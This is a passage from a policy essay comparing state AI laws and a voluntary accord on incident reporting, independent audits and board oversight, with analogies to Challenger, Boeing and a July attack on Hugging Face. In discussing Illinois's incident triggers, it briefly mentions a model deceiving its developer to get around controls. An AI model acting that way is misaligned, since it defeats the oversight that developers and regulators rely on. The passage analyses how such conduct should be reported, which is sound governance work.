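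Quarterly reports may also be too slow. If a quarterly report was equally likely to fall on any day, a disclosure made on 26 May would have had about a 50 percent chance of reaching OpenAI's directors before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. One made on 27 June would have had a 15 percent chance, and one made on 5 July a 7 percent chance. California's law already applied throughout those weeks, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone used the channel.

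Incident reports go to the state, not to directors. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's deadline is also 72 hours, but most of the events it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could argue over whether the July attack would count. Most near misses would not count, although they were the best early evidence at Texas City and NASA.

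Illinois's audit is stronger in some respects than anything the older companies faced. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the developer, must get access to whatever is reasonably necessary, and has to assess the company's internal controls in detail. But the audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's safety duties, including following its own safety policy. Such an audit could have approved NASA's last review before *Challenger*, because that review followed established procedure. It would have been more likely to catch Mulloy's failure to report his launch constraint, since NASA's rules required him to report it.

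The Senate's text doesn't require the auditor to report to the directors either. It only requires the company to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to state officials. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to directors, but the accord has no penalty for a company that drops out. Being covered by both would be most useful, because the developer would have to hire an auditor and would have a committee that has promised to read the results. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had a similar audit rule and removed it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

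The accord's committee is also the only body explicitly responsible for making sure the company corrects the problems it hears about. On paper, that addresses the sixth situation, in which leaders know about a problem and don't act. Boeing's safety committee left the stamping errors to managers, and an AI developer's directors could do the same with a problem at their company.

State rules may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, had proposed a change that would preserve more protective state laws. Trahan had not yet released the full text.
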